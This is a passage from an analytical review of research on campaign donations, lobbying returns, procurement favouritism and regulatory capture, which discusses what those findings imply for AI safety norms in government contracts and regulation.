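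Companies that the candidate paid to supply the campaign did about as well in government contracts as companies that donated to it. Some suppliers may have undercharged in the hope of later work, which would make the discount a disguised donation, and suppliers' contracts did grow with the value of what they had supplied. A new mayor may also have hired companies that had already proved reliable. Among donors, Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto found no sign that a company received larger contracts in the towns where it had given more. If donations were buying contracts, larger donations should have brought larger contracts. The pattern looks more like contracts going to a circle of businesses the mayor knows, with donating as one way to join that circle.

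Neither Brazilian study can show that the government got poor value. Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto had data on the companies that won contracts but not on those that bid and lost. They found that the winners' employment and wage bills stayed flat despite the extra revenue.

### United States: close races for Congress

In the draft paper *Political Influence and Government Investment*, Brogaard, Denes and Duchin (2016) counted the candidates backed by a company's PAC who won close congressional races and subtracted the number who lost them. The sample covered 931 listed companies and 82,771 contracts worth $1.0 trillion from 2001 to 2010.

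One additional net winner made a company 2.0 per cent more likely to receive a contract and 1.6 to 1.9 per cent more likely to win one without competition. For winners who sat on the committees for appropriations, budget or infrastructure, the effects on contracts were 2.9 to 7.0 times as large as for an average politician. These effects are small compared with the Brazilian ones, but they measure the addition of one ally among the 535 voting members of Congress, whereas a Brazilian mayor runs the town's procurement.

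Fazekas and colleagues object that close congressional races are rare, so relying on them discards most of the evidence. They say it would cut their own sample from hundreds of thousands of observations to a few hundred. Their alternative keeps nearly all contracts and compares similar ones. This covers typical cases but leaves more room for confounders, and neither method is clearly better. Results from both methods indicate that companies with political ties face less competition.

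### Better terms, often after signing

The American research is more useful on contract terms than on contract awards. In the 2016 sample, the average contract was worth $4.0 million at signing and $12.1 million by completion, so two-thirds of its final value came from later changes. Officials who want to help a company can do so more easily after the award, when it no longer faces competing bidders.

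Three versions of a study by Brogaard and his co-authors agree that politically connected companies gain when government contracts are renegotiated, but disagree about the size of those contracts at signing. *Political Connections, Incentives and Innovation* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2015) found that connected companies signed contracts that were 6.7 per cent larger, and the 2016 draft found that their contracts were $11.7 million larger. Both drafts also found that these companies were more likely to win increases in the award (by about 2 per cent) and extensions of the deadline (by 1.8 per cent in the first draft and 2.7 per cent in the second). The published article found instead that connected companies bid low and recovered the money later, when the contracts were renegotiated.

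The published version, *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts* (Brogaard, Denes and colleagues, 2021), also used a different source of chance, the sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians. A death ends a connection for reasons unrelated to the company, so a change in the company's treatment afterwards probably comes from losing the connection. Resignations are weaker evidence, since a scandal over contracts can itself cause one. Connected companies bid low and then renegotiated amounts, deadlines and incentives in their own favour, across industries and contract types. Boston College's *Getting Around the Lowest-Bidder Rule?* (2020) describes the low bid as a way to give the appearance of fairness.

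Some of these contract terms resemble safety duties. In the 2016 draft, Brogaard and colleagues classed a contract as monitored if the government checked the timeliness and quality of the work, for example by paying a fee that depended on an evaluation. Only 18.6 per cent of contracts had such features. One additional net winner made a company 2.1 per cent more likely to receive a contract with weaker monitoring. The gap was larger in the 2009 stimulus programme, which had very little oversight. Connected companies were 4.7 per cent more likely to win stimulus contracts with no built-in monitoring or incentives. Among connected companies, those with laxer contracts later performed worse and patented less, so they do not appear to have received lenient terms because they were unusually reliable.

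Houston and Ferris (2023), in *All Politics is Local*, measured terms with a "sweetheart index" that Ferris and other co-authors had introduced in 2019. A contract scores one point for each of four features that favour the supplier:

- The government covers the supplier's costs and adds a profit (a cost-plus contract).
- No other company bids.
- The contract runs for a long time.
- The supplier need not submit data on its costs or prices.

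Houston and Ferris scored the political power of each member of Congress, then added up the scores of the members each S&P 1500 company's PAC had given to. From 2008 to 2018, companies with higher totals had more and larger government contracts. Almost all of the association came from contributions to members whose district or state was one where the company did contract work.

A company with many federal contracts works in many districts, so under that definition it will have many "local" politicians even if none of them does anything for it. In the 2016 draft by Brogaard and colleagues, politicians from places where a company had no operations helped it about as much as others did, which is another reason for doubt. The close-election evidence deserves more weight here.

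The two sets of researchers also classify cost-plus contracts with award fees in opposite ways. These contracts earn a point on the sweetheart index because the supplier cannot easily lose money, but Brogaard and colleagues count them as monitored because the agency evaluates the work before paying the fee. Whether a term is lax depends on which of its effects the researcher considers, and the same will be true of AI contracts.

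### Political control of the agency

Fazekas and colleagues built a broader index of favouritism from seven warning signs. Four concern the award: only one company bid, the agency did not advertise the work, it did not hold a full and open competition, or it chose a solicitation type that limits competition. The other three are later changes to the contract, the contractor's registration in a tax haven, and its being on an official list of barred contractors. A statistical procedure that weights the signs by how often they occur together put nearly all the weight on the four award signs. The index therefore measures a lack of competition and barely captures the renegotiation that Brogaard and colleagues studied.

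Any one sign can have an innocent explanation, since an agency may need something that only one company makes. Fazekas and colleagues studied 440,987 contracts, comparing those awarded by the same buying office in the same state, industry and congressional term. They report that a rise in donations from $10,000 to $5 million is associated with an increase of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the index. If scores on the index followed a bell curve, that would move a contract from the middle to about the 60th percentile.

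Their own regression gives a slightly smaller figure. The index rises by 0.032 standard deviations for each unit of the natural logarithm of donations, so the predicted change is

0.032 × ln(5,000,000 / 10,000) = 0.032 × 6.2 ≈ 0.20

The 0.27 in the paper's results section corresponds to a rise in donations from $1,000. Either way, donations must increase several hundredfold to produce a modest change, and gifts totaling less than about $11,400 made no positive difference.

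The evidence that the recipient's party mattered is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Large gifts to the president's party were associated with an increase of 0.21 standard deviations, and large gifts to the opposition with an increase of 0.09, though the second association could be zero. The difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance. About half of the donating companies gave similar amounts to both parties, which also makes the effects hard to separate.

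Political control of the agency made a larger difference. Fazekas and colleagues compared executive departments, whose leaders the president appoints, with agencies that the law insulates from the White House. In the insulated agencies, larger gifts to the president's party made almost no difference to the index (0.001 per logarithmic unit). In executive departments, the effect was 0.017 per unit, so a rise from $10,000 to $5 million would add about 0.1 standard deviations. The largest gifts to the president's party, above $2.9 million, had an effect about a third of a standard deviation greater in executive departments than elsewhere, although that estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

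To test whether appointees were responsible, they used the rule that a contract above $12.5 million awarded without open competition needs approval from a senior official, usually a political appointee. This extra scrutiny ought to discourage favouritism. But if appointees favour donors, donors should welcome their involvement, and officials may even inflate a contract's budget to push it above the threshold.

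Only contracts with donors clustered just above $12.5 million. There was no such clustering at $650,000, where career staff usually handle approval. Crossing the $12.5 million line lowered the favouritism index by 0.09 standard deviations for companies that had not donated and by only 0.02 for donors. Neither drop is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and Fazekas and colleagues acknowledge that the clustering rules out a causal reading. The clustering is the stronger evidence, because it is hard to see an innocent reason for only donors' contracts to bunch at that figure.

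Fazekas and colleagues cite interviews by Daniel Bromberg that describe a gentler form of influence. A company competing for a contract writes to its senator or representative, whose office then writes to the agency asking it to treat the company fairly. The request isn't improper, but it lets the contracting officer know that a member of Congress is following the bid.

### Executives' personal gifts

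Fazekas and colleagues studied donations from individuals who had named a contractor as their employer, and the largest tended to come from senior managers. Their results therefore describe personal gifts as much as company policy. *CEO's Political Contribution and Rewards*, a 2024 draft, studies chief executives directly.

*CEO's Political Contribution and Rewards* (2024) covers about 2,500 listed US companies and 4,813 chief executives from 2000 to 2022. Two-thirds of the executives donated to a federal campaign between 1989 and 2022. When a chief executive gave more to members of Congress who oversaw a department, the company received more contracts from that department, often on better terms. This link also held among companies with no PAC, where the executive's donations could not be a proxy for the company's.

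This is still a correlation. The analysis controls for fixed differences between executives, companies, years and departments, but a company that sells aircraft will have both Pentagon contracts and reasons to know the legislators who oversee the Pentagon. Unless the analysis also controls for each company's standing relationship with each department, that relationship could produce the result. The draft dismisses the possibility that contracts lead to contributions partly because many executives keep giving after they retire. But retired executives have no contracts to win, so their continued giving also makes it less likely that the contributions are a calculated investment.

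Ideology can also influence contract awards without any campaign contribution. *Valuing Ideological Customer Capital Measurement through Procurement*, a conference paper, models procurement as an auction in which the government cares about a supplier's character as well as its price. It estimates that companies politically aligned with the buying agency had an advantage in office management, while in information technology, companies with lower carbon emissions and fewer women in leadership did better. Those two traits do not fit one party's platform, so "ideology" there may stand for something else about the companies.

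### From ordinary contracts to AI safety norms

None of these researchers studied a contract in which the disputed term was a safety norm. The closest equivalent is monitoring, which obliges a supplier to let the government check its work, much as a testing duty would. If AI contracts follow the pattern in the 2016 draft, developers with political connections will face lighter testing and reporting duties. There is no comparable evidence about spending aimed at making duties stricter. In all of the studies, influence made things easier for the company that had it, and none of the researchers looked for a company that used its influence to take on a heavier duty, as one of Yandle's "bootleggers" might.

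Usage restrictions are harder to fit to this research because they bind the customer. A higher price or a later deadline plainly favours the supplier, but with usage restrictions, two opposite outcomes could count as favouritism towards an AI developer. The government might accept a limit from a donor that it refuses from a rival, and the donation would then help put the norm into the contract. Or a donor might drop the limit and receive the contract as a reward, and the donation would then help keep the norm out. Unless researchers decide beforehand which outcome counts as a favour, they could read either one as proof that the donation influenced the contract.

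The methods also need many companies. Brogaard and colleagues had 931, while only a handful of developers can sell the government an advanced AI model. With so few, no comparison can separate the effect of a donation from the effects of other differences between developers. The warning signs in the favouritism index also become uninformative, because a single bid or a missing competition is normal in a market with very few sellers. Fazekas and colleagues point out that in technical fields such as IT, officials can write the specification to favour a particular company while the tender looks regular.

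The evidence does not cover gifts of the size or type of Greg Brockman's $25 million gift to Trump's super PAC. The US data cover gifts to candidates and parties, and the 2015 draft excludes super PACs. If the logarithmic slope held at that level, going from $5 million to $25 million would add only 0.05 standard deviations to the favouritism index. But a president is likely to know personally about a gift this large, so its effect may differ from that of many employees' donations adding up to the same amount. The close-election design cannot test this because it needs many races and there is only one president.

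The findings on political control transfer more easily. The Pentagon is an executive department, the kind of agency where Fazekas and colleagues found that donations mattered most. The Brazilian evidence also points to ruling parties working through their own appointees. Fazekas and colleagues' overall result held when they excluded defence agencies, so it does not depend on the arms industry, but this does not show how strong the effect is inside the Pentagon.

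The research on renegotiation suggests checking contracts after signing as well as at signing, because a later amendment could add limits for a developer that accepted an "any lawful use" clause or remove limits that a developer had announced. The federal contract database tracks changes in a contract's value and end date but, according to the 2016 draft, omits classified contracts. Outsiders would probably learn that a usage restriction had changed only if the developer or the department told them.

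## What lobbying earns and whom it reaches

Most lobbying concerns laws, which unlike contracts have no recorded value for any one company, so researchers have to estimate what a law was worth to the companies that lobbied on it. Around 2000, American organisations spent more than $2 billion a year on lobbying, over three times what political action committees gave in campaign contributions, according to *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2002). Estimates of the return on lobbying range from 22,000 per cent to almost nothing, partly because researchers use "return" for different calculations.

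### The 2004 tax holiday

The figure of a 22,000 per cent return on lobbying comes from Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009). *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* studied the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, which gave US companies one year to bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35 per cent. A company that brought home $1 billion could save up to $297.5 million. Companies had to state in their audited accounts how much they brought home under the Act, so the savings were unusually easy to measure.

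For the companies that had lobbied for the tax break, Alexander and her co-authors divided savings by lobbying spending. Tax Research UK's *22,000%*, quoting a Kansas City news site, reports that 93 multinationals spent $283 million and saved more than $62 billion, or about $220 for each dollar spent. The Christian Science Monitor (2009) reported that the drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million in 2003 and 2004 and saved more than $2 billion.

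The ratio is accurate for those companies, but an average company cannot expect to earn it, because the researchers chose a campaign that had succeeded. If nine similar campaigns had failed for each success, at the same cost, the average return would have been $22 per dollar instead of $220. WFIT (2012) pointed out in a radio report on the research that some companies probably lose money on lobbying. Stephen Mazza, one of the three researchers, told the Monitor that nobody knows whether such a return is normal, because it is usually impossible to estimate what a company gained.

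Congress might also have cut corporate taxes without the campaign. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014) explain in *Return on Political Investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* that the World Trade Organization had ruled a US export subsidy illegal, and that the European Union began charging tariffs in March 2004 to force its repeal. Repeal would save the Treasury about $50 billion, and companies competed over how Congress should spend it in an election year. More than fifty multinationals formed a coalition to lobby for the tax holiday. Exporters with little foreign income wanted a tax deduction for domestic production instead, and Congress put both measures in the Act. The return on lobbying should count only how much it improved the tax holiday's chances, which nobody knows.

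Companies that had not lobbied for the tax holiday could also use it, and they saved as much on each dollar they brought home as companies that had. Similarly, an AI developer that successfully lobbies to delay a testing requirement also delays it for its rivals.

Chen and colleagues asked how much more tax a company saved for each extra dollar of lobbying. A plain comparison would be misleading because companies with more money abroad had more to gain and so more reason to lobby. Chen and colleagues therefore needed something that affected a company's lobbying but not its foreign profits. They chose the ideology of the member of Congress who had historically received most of the company's PAC money, reasoning that a company with a conservative ally would need to lobby less for a tax cut. Using only the lobbying spending predicted by that ideology and the company's known economic motives,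 they estimated that an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings for the median company. That is about a seventh of the famous ratio, and they regard it as an upper bound because they left out lobbying in earlier years.

Even $32 per dollar is difficult to interpret as a payoff. Every company got the same tax rate, so one company's extra million could have raised its own savings mainly by making the law more likely to pass, which would have raised everyone else's savings too. It seems more likely that the companies expecting the largest savings spent the most. Using the ally's ideology corrects for this only if that ideology is otherwise unrelated to how much money a company keeps abroad. The two could easily be related, since industries differ in both.

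*Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) looks at all US companies with public financial statements, which avoids the problem of studying a single successful law. Companies that spent more on lobbying in one year paid a smaller share of their profits in tax the next year. For the average company that lobbies, 1 per cent more spending appears to lower the tax rate by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. For a company with $100 million in profits and a $1 million lobbying budget, an extra $10,000 would save between $500,000 and $1.6 million in tax.

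That relationship can't hold for large increases, because even at the lower figure, doubling the lobbying budget would cut a 35 per cent tax rate to nearly zero. The spending came before the tax cut, which makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't exclude it. A company planning an investment that qualifies for tax credits might hire lobbyists in advance, but it would have paid less tax even without their help. The cost to the government appears modest, according to *Lobbying and Taxes*, although individual companies gain a great deal.

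### Average and marginal returns

The effect of lobbying is easier to isolate for universities. They may not run PACs, so de Figueiredo and Silverman did not have to separate lobbying's effect from that of campaign contributions. Nearly all of the universities' lobbying was for earmarks, which legislators used to write into spending bills. An earmark gave an exact sum to a single named recipient, bypassing the usual competition for research money. The study covered 2,382 universities and colleges from 1997 to 1999 and controlled for academic quality with National Academy of Sciences rankings.

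Universities that lobbied spent an average of $125,726 a year on it and received $1.92 million in earmarks, about $15 per dollar spent. But some universities received earmarks without lobbying. After adjusting for this and other differences, de Figueiredo and Silverman found a return close to zero unless a university's representative or senator sat on an appropriations committee, which drafts the spending bills. Universities with a senator on the Senate committee received $11 to $17 per dollar, and those with a representative on the House committee received $20 to $36.

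These figures are average returns, meaning the total gain divided by the total spending. A university deciding whether to spend more needs the marginal return, which is the gain from the next dollar. De Figueiredo and Silverman's main model has the form

gain = b × ln(1 + L)

where L is lobbying spending and b measures how strongly earmarks respond. The average return is b × ln(1 + L) / L, and the marginal return is b / (1 + L). The average is therefore about ln(1 + L) times the marginal return. For a university that spends $126,000, ln(1 + L) is 11.7, so if its next dollar earns exactly $1, its average return will be almost $12.

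The estimates fit this pattern closely. With a senator on the committee, the average return per dollar spent on lobbying was $11.79 and the marginal return was $1.00. With a representative on the House committee, the figures were $15.64 and $1.29. So a university can earn more than 1,000 per cent on its total lobbying and still have little reason to spend more.

The average return is also the less reliable of the two. If b is 126,000, the first $1,000 of lobbying brings in about $870,000, while the last $63,000 brings in only about $87,000. Most of the average return comes from the first few thousand dollars, but organisations that spent less than $20,000 did not have to report it, so the shape of the curve in that range is an assumption. The returns that companies and campaign groups quote for lobbying for or against an AI rule will almost always be averages.

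The gap between average and marginal returns helps answer Tullock's question of why there is so little money in politics, at least for universities that already lobbied. It doesn't explain why about 95 per cent of universities with a committee member did not lobby. De Figueiredo and Silverman suggest that many doubted whether earmarks were a legitimate way to fund research. In the published 2006 article, 10 per cent more lobbying brought 2.8 per cent more in earmarks for universities with a House committee member and 3.5 per cent more for those with a Senate one.

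### Small effects, large stakes

Unlike with earmarks, companies often lobby on both sides of a bill, and most bills fail. Companies also choose which bills to lobby on, which makes it hard to establish whether lobbying caused an outcome. De Figueiredo and Richter (2013), in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, list this problem among the field's main challenges. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, addressed it with a model of how companies decide what to spend.

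Kang's data cover every energy policy that members of the US Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, except those in spending bills. Kang counts each single-issue part of a bill as a separate policy because Congress often moves these parts from one bill to another. A solar tax credit, for example, failed in an energy bill and then passed in the 2008 bank rescue. Congress enacted 45 of the 538 policies, or 8.4 per cent, and more than 70 per cent never reached the floor of either chamber. Kang grouped the main lobbying companies and trade associations into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables.

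Congress enacted 23 per cent of policies when all four coalitions lobbied on them, but below 1 per cent when one or more stayed out. This difference may reflect the policies' prospects rather than the power of lobbying, since coalitions have little reason to spend money on a policy that has no chance.

In Kang's model, the probability p that Congress enacts a policy is

p = (π + F) / (1 + F + A)

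where π is the probability without lobbying, F is the combined effort of supporters and A that of opponents. Effort grows much more slowly than spending, so ten times as much money produces only about twice the effort. With no lobbying on either side, p equals π. The estimates imply that $3 million spent in favour of a policy with no chance would raise its probability by 0.05 percentage points. The same sum spent against a policy otherwise certain to pass would lower its probability by 1.2 points.

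On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by 0.054 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.4. When both sides lobbied, about a fifth of their effects cancelled out. Yet coalitions earned 137 to 152 per cent on their spending because an average policy was worth more than $500 million to them. In an invented example, a policy is worth $800 million to a coalition, and $330,000 of lobbying raises its chance of passing by only a tenth of a percentage point. The expected gain is $800,000, or $470,000 after costs, a return of 142 per cent.

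Kang's method partly guarantees a positive return, because it assumes that coalitions lobby only when they expect to gain and that they spend until the next dollar earns back exactly a dollar. The data determine the size of the return, but they could not have shown that companies waste their money. An external comparison gives the estimates some support. The model puts the average value of a policy directly affecting the renewables coalition at $770 million, and 27 policies that committed a stated sum of public money, most of them for renewable energy, averaged $736 million.

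Kang takes the list of proposed policies as given, so the estimate leaves out any influence on what legislators propose. Companies may keep a requirement to test AI models from appearing in a bill, and these data would not show it. Kang also warns against applying the results to other policy areas.

Kang tracked the 493 failed policies for another four years. Congress enacted only two of them, both on preventing oil spills, in 2010 after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. In 2007 and 2008, only opposing coalitions had lobbied on those two. Two cases prove little, but they fit what Peltzman's model of regulation would predict after a visible accident.

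### Money and the status quo

Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors reached a similar conclusion in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They randomly sampled 98 issues that lobbyists were working on, interviewed the main advocates on each, and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002. Most of the policies did not change in that time, and the better-funded side had no reliable advantage. Kang reports that they found only a modest correlation between resources and success, which applied to organisations defending the status quo.

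Baumgartner and his co-authors give several reasons why defenders of existing policy have an easier task. Supporters of a change must get busy officials to pay attention, then win at every stage from the committee to the president's signature, while opponents need to win only once. Opponents can also point to the unknown consequences of a change. Kang's estimates show the same asymmetry, though it disappears under a different formula for p. According to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, companies that expected to lose money from the American climate bill of 2009 lobbied significantly more effectively than those that expected to gain.

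In disputes over AI safety norms, whoever defends the current rules has the advantage. This helps opponents of a new federal testing duty, and it helps defenders of existing state laws when Congress considers a bill to pre-empt them. Spending in favour of stricter rules should therefore look ineffective in the first case and effective in the second, even if it has the same effect in both.

Campaign contributions are also only weakly connected with outcomes. A review by Ansolabehere and colleagues found little link between contributions and votes, but it reports one exception. Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 contribution from sugar PACs made a legislator almost certain to vote for the sugar programme in 1985. He estimated that the programme, which passed by 267 votes to 146, would have lost by 203 to 210 without the contributions. The industry gave $192,000, and the programme was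 worth about $1.1 billion a year to it.

Companies did not behave as if such returns were common. In 2000, only 60 per cent of the 500 largest US companies had a PAC, and the average PAC contribution was $1,700, against a limit of $10,000. Ansolabehere and colleagues allow that contributions may buy policy in certain niches. The sugar programme is a plausible example because most voters have never heard of it. Some technical AI rules might be another, but a prominent fight over autonomous weapons would not be.

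### What investors think a friendly winner is worth

Votes and bills don't show less visible favours, such as a word with a regulator. Stock prices should reflect these favours, because investors will pay more for shares in a company they expect to benefit. Researchers look at abnormal returns, the part of a share's price movement that the wider market does not explain. Two groups combined this measure with the close-election design that others have applied to government contracts, and reached opposite conclusions.

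Akey's *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (2015) found that after close elections to Congress, companies that had backed the winner had abnormal returns 3 per cent higher than companies that had backed the loser. *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), by Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, found no detectable gain. They summarise the paper for the Cato Institute, and Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) gives more of their numbers.

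| | Akey | Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Special elections to Congress, held outside the normal calendar | 18,744 races for Congress, governorships and state legislatures, 1980–2010 |
| Gain from backing a narrow winner | 3% of share value | 0.05%, which could be chance |
| Range | 1.7% to 6.8% in the 2013 draft | Effects above 0.3% ruled out |

The smallest gap in Akey's draft is more than five times the largest effect that Fowler and his co-authors consider possible, so the margin of error cannot explain the difference. Akey chose special elections because on a normal election day hundreds of results arrive together, sometimes including a new president, which makes it hard to isolate investors' reaction to any one race. That is an advantage, but the extra noise of a general election should make an estimate less precise without pulling it towards zero, and Fowler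 and his co-authors had enough races to get a precise answer.

Close special elections are rare, and all the companies that backed the same candidate share one result. If 500 companies had donated in ten races, chance would have decided only ten outcomes, and unrelated news about one industry in a single week could move the average. But the type of election cannot be the whole explanation, because in the 2013 draft Akey also found gains in general elections.

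Akey's estimate seems too large to be a return on the contribution itself. For a company worth $1 billion, 3 per cent is $30 million, and Akey acknowledges that a few thousand dollars could hardly buy that much. He treats the contribution as a sign of a wider relationship, because companies in his sample spent $19 on lobbying for every dollar they gave to sitting members of Congress, and a third of the companies employed a former government official. Other connections do not always help, and Akey cites research in which companies lost value when a politician with educational ties to their directors narrowly won.

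For a typical contribution, the larger sample deserves more weight. Fowler and his co-authors also found no effect when they looked separately at Senate races, governors, and elections after the *Citizens United* ruling. To check races that were not close, they tracked betting odds on 119 Senate contests from 2004 to 2010 and found that a donor's shares did not rise when its candidate's chances improved. Both designs largely leave out committee chairs with safe seats, as Spenkuch acknowledges. Akey's results suggest these chairs may be the allies who matter most, because companies that lost a connection to the Senate Appropriations Committee also lost $1.9 billion in sales the following year.

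A null result for share value is also compatible with a high return on contributions. The median company in Fowler's data was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle, spread over several races. For that company, the statistically insignificant 0.05 per cent gain in share value would be worth $500,000, and the upper limit of 0.3 per cent would be worth $3 million. Contributions may therefore be a good investment for the donor even if their effect on policy is too small to detect, much as Kang found for lobbying.

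Changes in the law provide another test because they apply to all politically active companies at once. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* found that rulings affecting hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving did not visibly change the market value of the companies concerned. But when a law tightened the rules on lobbying, affected companies' shares fell by 0.7 per cent over three days and 1.4 per cent over 21 days, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*. Investors apparently saw more value in lobbying than in contributions, although other news could easily have affected share prices over 21 days.

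### Who gets the meeting

The evidence that money buys access is much stronger than the evidence that it buys policy. In a randomised experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with the liberal advocacy group CREDO Action, which asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its members in their districts to discuss a bill. All the prospective attendees had donated to political campaigns, but the group revealed this to only some of the offices, chosen at random. It told the other offices that the attendees were local constituents.

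Congressional offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff 2.4 per cent of the time when they believed the attendees were ordinary constituents, and 12.5 per cent of the time when they knew the attendees were donors. If meetings with other senior staff are included, donors got one three to four times as often. Shared ideology cannot explain the difference, because the offices told about the donations were chosen randomly. The numbers of meetings were small, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The attendees were asking for action on behalf of an advocacy group, which suggests that donors who want stricter rules can get this kind of access, as can companies that want looser ones.

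Lobbyists' revenue is a second measure of what access is worth. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by 24 per cent. The lobbyists still had their policy knowledge, so the drop measures what clients had been paying for the connection. The drop was larger when the departing politician had been more senior or had sat on more powerful committees.

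Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi (2014) asked whether lobbyists sell expertise or connections. If they sold expertise, a health specialist would stay with health policy when a friendly senator moved to the defence committee. Instead, lobbyists tended to follow politicians they had ties to and take up the new committee's subjects. Politicians did listen to a group of specialists from the opposing party, so expertise has some value, but connections earned the more consistent premium.

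If the lobbying market rewards connections over knowledge, the person explaining AI model testing to a senator may be there because they used to work in the senator's office. The senator would then get less reliable information than in models of lobbying as expert advice. But a former aide whom the senator trusts may be a better judge of which experts to bring along.

These studies show that clients pay for access, but not that access changes policy. Kang notes that the benefits of a connection may go to the lobbyist rather than the client. A client who cannot see what happens in a meeting may keep paying for access without getting anything.

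Several things have to go right between a meeting and a changed policy. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, being known as a donor raised the chance of a top-level meeting by about 10 percentage points. Suppose that one such meeting in ten changes the official's position, and that one official's position decides the outcome one time in twenty. Both figures are invented. The donation then changes the chance of the policy by

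0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or 0.05 percentage points, which happens to be about the size of Kang's average effect for lobbying. A large effect on access can therefore coexist with a tiny effect on laws. A meeting may also go to someone with whom the official already agrees, in which case nothing changes except perhaps how much work the official puts into the issue.

The last of the three numbers depends on who makes the decision. If a single official decides on a contract clause, then with the same invented figures, the donation changes the outcome by 1 percentage point, twenty times as much. Access should therefore matter more for usage restrictions in contracts and for executive orders than for legislation.

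## Regulatory capture in agencies and in AI policy

Legislators leave much of the policy detail to agencies. Campaign contributions reach agency officials only indirectly, but companies can comment on a draft rule, ask for meetings, hire former officials or sue. Even an agency that served only the public would sometimes write rules that suit the companies it regulates, so a favorable rule alone does not show that the agency was captured, though critics often call it that.

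### A test for capture

Two Harvard scholars, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- a model of the public interest, stated clearly enough that others could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

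Much of the earlier research met only part of this standard. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms stopped asking for changes to US limits on cotton dust once they complied with them. He presumed they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, broad public support or the general difficulty of changing American rules could also explain why the limits survived.

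In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' federal regulator. Olney called its supervision "almost entirely nominal" and expected it to adopt the railroads' views as it aged. His letter is only a forecast by one man with a stake in the matter, so it doesn't prove capture, though scholars have cited it as proof ever since.

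Few cases could pass the full test. Carpenter and Moss name the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the US airline industry until it was abolished, as probably the closest American example, yet they still find the evidence of the airlines' causal role elusive. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture because they think false accusations are far more common. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in The New Rambler, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" because people disagree about what the public interest is. In ProMarket, Carpenter has suggested a practical substitute for the public interest, which is the purpose of the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works only where a statute exists, so it helps little with an AI safety norm that rests on agency guidance or an executive order.

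Capture can also be weak or strong. Suppose a testing duty for AI models, written purely in the public interest, would bring net benefits of $100 million a year. If lobbying adds exemptions that reduce the benefits to $60 million, the capture is weak, and the remedy is to remove the exemptions. If lobbying turns the duty into a rule that leaves the public $10 million worse off than having no rule, the capture is strong, and the public would do better with no rule or a completely new one.

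Capture can make rules stricter or laxer. Stigler and his followers worried about rules that keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture, and they use "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry gets rules loosened or left unenforced. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Weak capture | Strong capture |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-barrier capture | A testing duty prevents accidents, but its flat cost drives some small developers out of business | A licensing scheme prevents no harm and leaves only two developers in the market |
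| Corrosive capture | A testing duty catches some dangerous models but exempts others that it should cover | Tests that catch nothing persuade buyers that unsafe models are safe |

Carpenter and Moss think that most plausible cases of capture in recent decades are corrosive, including some uses of pre-emption. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national banks and savings institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss consider capture less likely when elected legislators loosen a rule than when an agency does, because voters can punish legislators. A vote in Congress to override state AI laws would therefore be harder to classify as capture than an agency ruling with the same effect.

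They also acknowledge that labour unions or activists, who may value safety more than the public does, can capture a regulation. The three conditions therefore apply equally to donors who want stricter AI rules.

### Comments on federal rules

US agency rules are a good place to look for industry influence because the rulemaking procedure leaves a written record. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and responds to the substantive ones when it issues the final rule. Researchers can compare the two versions to see whose requests the agency granted.

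Early studies found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence, according to the literature review in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and found, contrary to those studies, that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules. Business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

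That result supports the second of Carpenter and Moss's conditions, a shift towards the industry, and part of the third, but it does not measure the public interest. If a company shows that a safety deadline is impossible to meet and the agency extends it, the rule has shifted towards the company but may also have improved. The number of business comments may signal a proposal's cost, as lobbying expenses can in Potters and van Winden's model.

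Public comments show only part of how groups lobby agencies. Groups also talk to agencies before a rule is proposed, when they can keep an idea out of the proposal. They can lobby again later at the president's Office of Management and Budget, which reviews many rules. Haeder and Yackee examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review in *Influence and the Administrative Process*. Lobbying was associated with changes to the rule, and change was more likely when only business groups lobbied. A researcher who studied only the comments on those rules would miss these changes or attribute them to something else.

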